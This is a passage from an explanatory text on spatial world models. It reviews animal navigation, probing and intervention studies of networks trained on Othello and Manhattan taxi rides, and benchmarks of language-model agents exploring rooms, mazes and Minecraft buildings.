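No study described here measured both map size and general intelligence in a way that allows a direct comparison, but the evidence suggests that they are only loosely related. Tolman's sunburst maze provides weak evidence because it is such a poor test of maps. Rats bred to be good at mazes chose the shortcut no more often than rats bred to be bad at them, and squirrel monkeys later did no better than rodents. The taxi drivers provide better evidence. Trainees who learned the layout of London had started with about the same scores on tests of reasoning and memory as those who did not, and the two groups differed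 mainly in how many hours they spent training.

Across species, the size of an animal's map seems to depend on how it lives. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in several thousand places each autumn and finds many of them months later, some under snow. Few people could do the same without notes. A defender of the proposal can reply that the nutcracker is very good at one task that needs a large model, while people manage a much wider range of such tasks. That reply is reasonable, but it makes intelligence depend on the variety of models an animal can build, so the size of its largest map is no longer enough to measure it.

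## Tests of the maps inside trained neural networks

A trained neural network is easier to examine than a person or an animal because researchers can record every number in it, change any of them and run the same journey again. In this section, the size of a map is the number of bits needed to write it out in full, and the size of a network is its number of parameters.

### How to look for a map

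At each step of a journey, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activity. Researchers train a probe for position by recording one layer's activity and the true position over many journeys, then fitting a simple formula that estimates the position from the activity. They then test the formula on new journeys.

If the probe works, the activity contains the information, but the probe may be doing part of the calculation. For example, if a network only copies its input, "east, east, north", into its activity, a powerful probe could add up the moves and calculate the position itself. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple, testing it on places it was not fitted to, and fitting the same probe to an untrained network for comparison. If the probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

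An *intervention* can show that the network uses the information, which a probe cannot. Researchers change the network's activity and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Bush and colleagues did this to make the Sokoban player walk the longer route. A failed intervention is weaker evidence, because a network may hold several copies of the same information, and changing one may not be enough.

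Researchers can also reconstruct a network's map from its behaviour alone, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues does from an agent's choices. This captures any information the network acts on, wherever it is stored. But it cannot distinguish a wrong map from a correct map on which the network has lost track of its position.

### Othello boards and blind robots

The best-known early example is Othello-GPT. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from Othello, a two-player game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The networks learned to predict the next move but were never given the board. The researchers could still use probes to read from the networks' activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Recording this for the whole board takes about 101 bits. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a different board,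 the predicted moves changed to fit that board.

Li's team needed fairly complex probes because of how they labeled the pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that a much simpler kind works if the pieces are labeled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and one on artificial games. Both did about equally well on probes and on predicting legal moves. The researchers then tested whether each network made the same predictions after different openings that led to the same board. The network trained on artificial games mostly passed, but the one trained on championship games failed for most pairs of openings. When the researchers forced unusual moves, the network trained on artificial games still played almost without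 error, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Also in 2023, Erik Wijmans and colleagues studied simulated robots that could sense only their own movement. These blind robots reached their goals in unfamiliar buildings about 95 per cent of the time, largely by following walls. A decoder could recover a rough floor plan from a robot's memory, and a second robot that started with that memory took shortcuts. Like the people in Ho's mazes, the robots remembered mainly what the task required, and the floor plan left out many of the first robot's detours.

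### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The most thoroughly studied case is a set of networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi rides. They took real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride is a line of text that gives the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions such as "N" and "SW", and an end marker. The networks learned to predict the next item in the line without being given the map or a list of the intersections along the way.

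Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random traffic delays, and some from random drives. In the table, a valid ride uses only real streets and ends at the destination. A detour replaces the network's chosen turn with another legal turn, picked at random.

| Training rides | Legal next turns | Accuracy of a probe for position | Valid rides without detours | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
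|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | almost 100% | 91% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with delays | almost 100% | 92% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random drives | almost 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes in Manhattan found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of intersections, so it passed the usual tests of whether a network has learned the street map. But when one turn in ten was chosen for it, it almost never completed a valid ride.

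Vafa and colleagues explain why counting legal moves is a weak test. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because the columns are rarely full. A test of whether a program tracks the state has to look at longer sequences.

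A stricter test compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both, so a network that tracks its location correctly should accept the same ones for each. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random drives scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each network's output. They asked each network for rides between 6,400 pairs of intersections, then used a program to fit streets to those rides. The program used real streets and added a false one only when a ride required it. For the network trained on random drives, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross other streets.

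When the researchers took correct rides and introduced random errors at the same rate as the network's, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one, so isolated mistakes in copying directions can't explain the network's result. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". However, the comparison doesn't rule out a network that has the right map but sometimes mistakes its position, because that network's errors would also follow a pattern.

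### Opening the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the network trained on random drives. It has 48 layers, and each layer's activity consists of 1,600 numbers.

The network's representation of each intersection was estimated by averaging its activity over many rides there and subtracting the average for all intersections, which gives a pattern of 1,600 numbers. On new rides, the best-matching pattern was the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

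The researchers then changed the taxi's position in the network's activity but left the ride itself unchanged. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. From another intersection, T, one block west of the destination, the right move is east. The researchers subtracted the pattern for X, added the pattern for T, and checked whether the network chose east. In 200 such cases, it chose the right move for T 93 per cent of the time. It never did so without the change, and it did so 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections. For 94 per cent of the 4,202 intersections tested, the test succeeded in more than half of the cases.

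It is somewhat harder to show that the network has learned the streets. The researchers could read exactly which directions are legal at an intersection from its pattern alone 99.4 per cent of the time. To test whether the network had also learned where each street leads, they inserted a pattern, fed in a move and noted which of the 4,516 intersection patterns grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. Separate probes for the next intersection were right 89.2 per cent of the time.

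These probes are large enough to store the street list themselves, so the choice of test matters. Beckmann and colleagues tested the probes at intersections they had not been fitted to, and probes fitted to shuffled answers were right only 0.03 per cent of the time. The information therefore came from the network. In the remaining tenth of cases, the tests cannot show whether the network lacks the information or the probes miss it.

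Latitude and longitude can also be read from the patterns. A simple formula accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation in both at intersections it had not been fitted to. But the same formula accounted for about half of that variation when applied to an untrained network, so much of a high score can come from the input. The researchers did not show that the network uses these coordinates.

### Keeping track and heading for the goal

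The taxi network estimates its position at each step from its estimates at earlier steps. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the earlier positions from its activity during rides of about 30 moves, they could read its current position with only 14.8 per cent accuracy, down from 99.8 per cent. When they left the last six positions in place, accuracy was 91.7 per cent. Erasing the same amount of unrelated activity had no effect.

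The network also contains a pattern that rotates with the direction of the destination, which the researchers call a *goal compass*. They could read the direction from this pattern with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a direction they chose and let the taxi drive 12 moves, the taxi followed that direction, also with a typical error of 18 degrees.

Without the compass, the network could still follow the streets, and at least 99.5 per cent of the taxi's moves were legal. But the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent with the compass.

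### Why the taxi gets lost

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the rides that Vafa's team had used to draw the impossible map, and the network made an illegal move in 8.5 per cent of them. They also ran a hard version of the detour test, replacing three quarters of the turns with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The network made an illegal move in 25.6 per cent of those rides.

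The cause is crowding: the network has patterns for more than 4,500 intersections, and nearly all the variation between them lies in 244 dimensions. The average angle between a pattern and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, whereas patterns that did not overlap would be at right angles. Activating one pattern therefore partly activates others. This arrangement, called *superposition*, causes little trouble while the signal for the true position is strong.

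The signal weakens in situations that training rarely covered. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, while the test rides began 32 moves away. A network trained on random drives also wanders, so it may have made 60 moves and still be at least 20 moves from the goal. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of the test rides, but they accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves that ended rides. When the true signal is weak and the background activity is strong, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the network then picks a turn that would be legal there.

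Many such mix-ups do no harm. The network mostly confuses intersections that have the same legal turns, because their patterns tend to be similar. It can then recover its true position from its record of recent positions.

To check this explanation, the researchers added the correct position pattern after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, which eliminated about two thirds of the faulty rides. In the hard detour test, the success rate rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Errors about position are therefore the main cause of illegal moves in ordinary test rides, but they explain a smaller part of the failures under detours. Some of those failures probably occur because the network wanders and has too few moves left to reach the destination.

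Beckmann and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity on the stricter test of Vafa and colleagues, using 146 pairs of routes to the same place. The activity showed the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, as the continuations made the rides long and unusual.

For the network trained on random drives, then, the conclusion that it had failed to learn the street map was wrong. Vafa and colleagues were right that its behaviour was unreliable, and right that counting legal turns had concealed this. Their conclusion holds up better for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann's team could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy in one of these and 17.1 per cent in the other, though both had a working compass. (The probes of Vafa's team read the position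 of the same kind of network 91 per cent of the time on average, so these figures depend partly on the method.)

This difference fits the idea of a required model. A network that only continues shortest routes doesn't need to know what happens after a wrong turn. Random drives include all kinds of wrong turns, so predicting them requires most of the map. The network with the best routes had the poorest map and could not recover when forced off its route.

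### A small map in a large network

A plain list of Manhattan's streets can use 13 bits for each street's starting intersection, 3 for its compass direction and 13 for its ending intersection. At 29 bits a street, all 9,846 streets take 285,534 bits, or less than 36 kilobytes.

The network trained on random drives has 1.5 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.5 bits per parameter in other networks. At that capacity, the street list would fit into about 82,000 parameters, so the network has room for about 18,000 copies. It also has to track its position, choose turns and imitate the statistics of random drives, and no one knows how many parameters each of these takes. But the number of parameters is plainly a very poor measure of the map's size.

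The same point holds for a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues examined. It also had 48 layers but only 384 numbers in each, so it had about a seventeenth as many parameters.

| | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Next intersection read correctly | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| Test rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 96.7% |
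| Success in the hard detour test | 63.1% | 77.5% |

The smaller network's map is about as good, though its streets are slightly less clear, and it confuses its position a third as often. A network can therefore navigate better without having a larger or more accurate map, but a comparison of one network of each size can't show that smaller networks navigate better in general. A third network, of the smaller size, was also trained to predict its own next internal state. Probes read the next intersection correctly from it 94.8 per cent of the time, so the extra training task affected the clarity of the streets more than the number of parameters did.

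### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can also test a network by teaching it something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, tested whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned the physics behind them, the step that Isaac Newton took after Johannes Kepler. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton explained those orbits by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and falls with the square of the distance between them, a law that applies to much more than orbits.

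Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a network generalises from a few examples. In the grid town, one could assign every junction a 0 or a 1 at random, give the network the number at the end of a few routes, and have it predict the number for other routes. A network that organises routes by where they end should predict the same number for two routes that end at the same junction. Its predictions for routes to different junctions should often differ. The researchers repeat this with many random assignments, because no single prediction for an unseen junction is right or wrong.

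Researchers trained a network on simulated solar systems, giving it the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using a small set of examples, but its predictions were poor. When a program searched for formulas to fit the predicted forces, the results did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and they changed with the sample of solar systems.

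This shows that the network did not readily extend what it had learned from positions to forces. It is weaker evidence about what networks in general can learn, because the training task hardly required Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a regular orbit that Kepler's laws are enough to describe. Representing forces would have been more useful if the network had to predict planets disturbing each other or rockets changing course.

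Another limit of the inductive bias probe is that a low score doesn't show that a network lacks a map. In Othello and in a simple world of positions on a line or grid, Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to treat two states alike if both allowed the same next moves. They took this as a sign that the networks had learned the legal moves instead of the state. But the taxi network also groups intersections by their legal turns, and it still keeps them distinct enough to identify nearly all of them. The score shows how a network generalises after further training, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse it.

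### Language models that explore

The taxi network learned one city over millions of rides, but a language model acting as an agent has to learn a new place during a single visit, without changing its parameters. It can also write down what it has learned, so researchers can ask it for a map. That map may differ from whatever guides the model's actions, but anyone can check it against the real place.

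In *Theory of Space* (February 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues put language models in three connected rooms with 12 objects. The models could turn, look and walk to objects they saw, and they decided when to stop exploring. They then answered questions such as what they would see from an object's position. In a second condition, the models instead read a record of a simple program's exploration. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

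| | Images, explores itself | Images, reads the record | Text, explores itself | Text, reads the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 57.1 | 72.0 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.6 | 43.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 |
| Three people | 96.4 | not tested | 86.7 | not tested |

The map the models had to form takes only 108 bits. Each room has 36 squares, and each of the 12 objects needs 7 bits for its position and 2 for the direction it faces. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the true map, both scored about 95 per cent, so their difficulty was in making the map rather than using it.

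In the maps they wrote during exploration, the models often misjudged which way an object faced when they explored using images. They also replaced correct entries with wrong ones as they explored further. When the researchers secretly moved objects after the first exploration, the models tended to keep reporting the old positions, even after seeing the new ones.

The way an agent stores what it sees also matters. In *Thinking on Maps* (December 2025), Wei, Liu and colleagues let five models explore small maps of districts in 15 cities through a five-by-five-square window, then asked them multiple-choice questions about directions, distances and routes. A fixed rule chose where the models went. Under one rule, scores ranged from 44 per cent for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and other rules changed them by less than 10 points. Recording the same visit as an ordered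 list of places or as a network of places and roads raised scores much more, especially for planning routes.

Some agents fail at far simpler exploration. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (July 2026) gave language models only the rules of a maze and the text of their previous moves. None of the models tested did better than moving at random in mazes of five by four squares or more. The best model in smaller mazes was Gemini-3.1-Flash-Light, a lightweight model, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

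Newer models have also had trouble in larger buildings. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, August 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each had to inspect a building of four to six rooms during an evacuation alarm and choose the safest room for people to gather in. One version of the test kept the model's map in a separate program, and another left the model to remember everything from the record of its visit.

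The eight models with freely available parameters left rooms unvisited in 95 per cent of runs. The other three explored more, but two of them stopped too early when they had the separate map. Without that map, most models lost some of the objects they had already noted, especially in larger buildings. Swapping the names of two rooms and nothing else changed the choice of 7 of the 11 models, which suggests that they relied partly on what rooms with those names are usually like. To save money, La Malfa and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it low in Gemini 4 Argon, so these models can probably do better.

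### When the agent gets a map

The strongest recent results come from a test that gives the agent a map. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used copies of 30 real places, from Midtown Manhattan to Buckingham Palace, built in the computer game Minecraft. Each of the 180 tasks names between 2 and 12 stops to visit in order. The agent sees the game through screenshots and can open a map with the stops marked, but it has to find the doors, stairs and passages itself.

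| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, highest reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lowest reasoning effort | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% |

Both rows for Claude Opus 5 show results for the same network, with the same parameters and map. More reasoning raised its success rate by almost 16 points and cut the distance it travelled by more than half. As with route planners and Go programs, extra computation can improve an agent's results without changing its stored knowledge.

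In one task in a copy of the White House, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found a passage blocked and spent 143 minutes going back and forth between the nearby rooms. GPT-6 Astra came through the same doorway, looked around and reached the target by another door within 2.4 minutes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose by 6.1 points when Cao and colleagues showed it its coordinates, a small local map and markers visible from any distance, but fell by 2.8 points when they drew the whole route on the ground. An agent that fails with the route drawn on the ground evidently lacks something other than a map. Every agent had a map from the start, so these scores don't measure how well GPT-6 Astra would build one.

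### Looking inside a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026). The model had to cross a grid with walls, and it received the whole grid as text. The best probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly. They placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they were poor at finding walls.

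On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probes read. Arghal and colleagues therefore suggest that many of its failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is possible, but a wrong move can also look right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than the probes' grid.

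The researchers also tried to edit the model's activity so that it represented the agent or the goal in a different position. The model's actions changed only when they altered all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. In the taxi network, changing a single layer was enough. The language model can read the grid again at any point, so it may not need to rely on the stored copy that the probes found.

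### When the agent gets a simulator

In principle, an exact simulator is more useful than a map because it shows what an action would lead to. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested whether language models benefit from having one. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. Before acting, an agent could try any action in a perfect copy of the environment. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks for five of the nine models.

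| Model | Without the simulator | With the simulator | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate every action first, average performance fell further. Agents often kept replanning after each simulation without moving on, or misread what the simulation showed. Agents that called the simulator more often tended to fail more often, but the calls may not have caused the failures, since an agent may ask for more simulations when a task is hard.

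A simulator only predicts the results of the actions an agent tries in it. The agent still has to choose those actions, judge whether the results are promising and decide when to stop. MuZero had the same difficulty when it searched evenly through all actions with a perfect simulator but unreliable estimates of value. GPT-5 gained most on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent, and in Sokoban, where it rose from 6 to 14 per cent. In both, one wrong move can ruin the attempt, so checking a move first is especially useful.

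GPT-5 dates from 2025, and much stronger agents now exist. GPT-6 Astra is better at finding another way round a blocked passage, and current agents may also be better at deciding what to simulate. To find out, researchers would have to run them with and without the same simulator.
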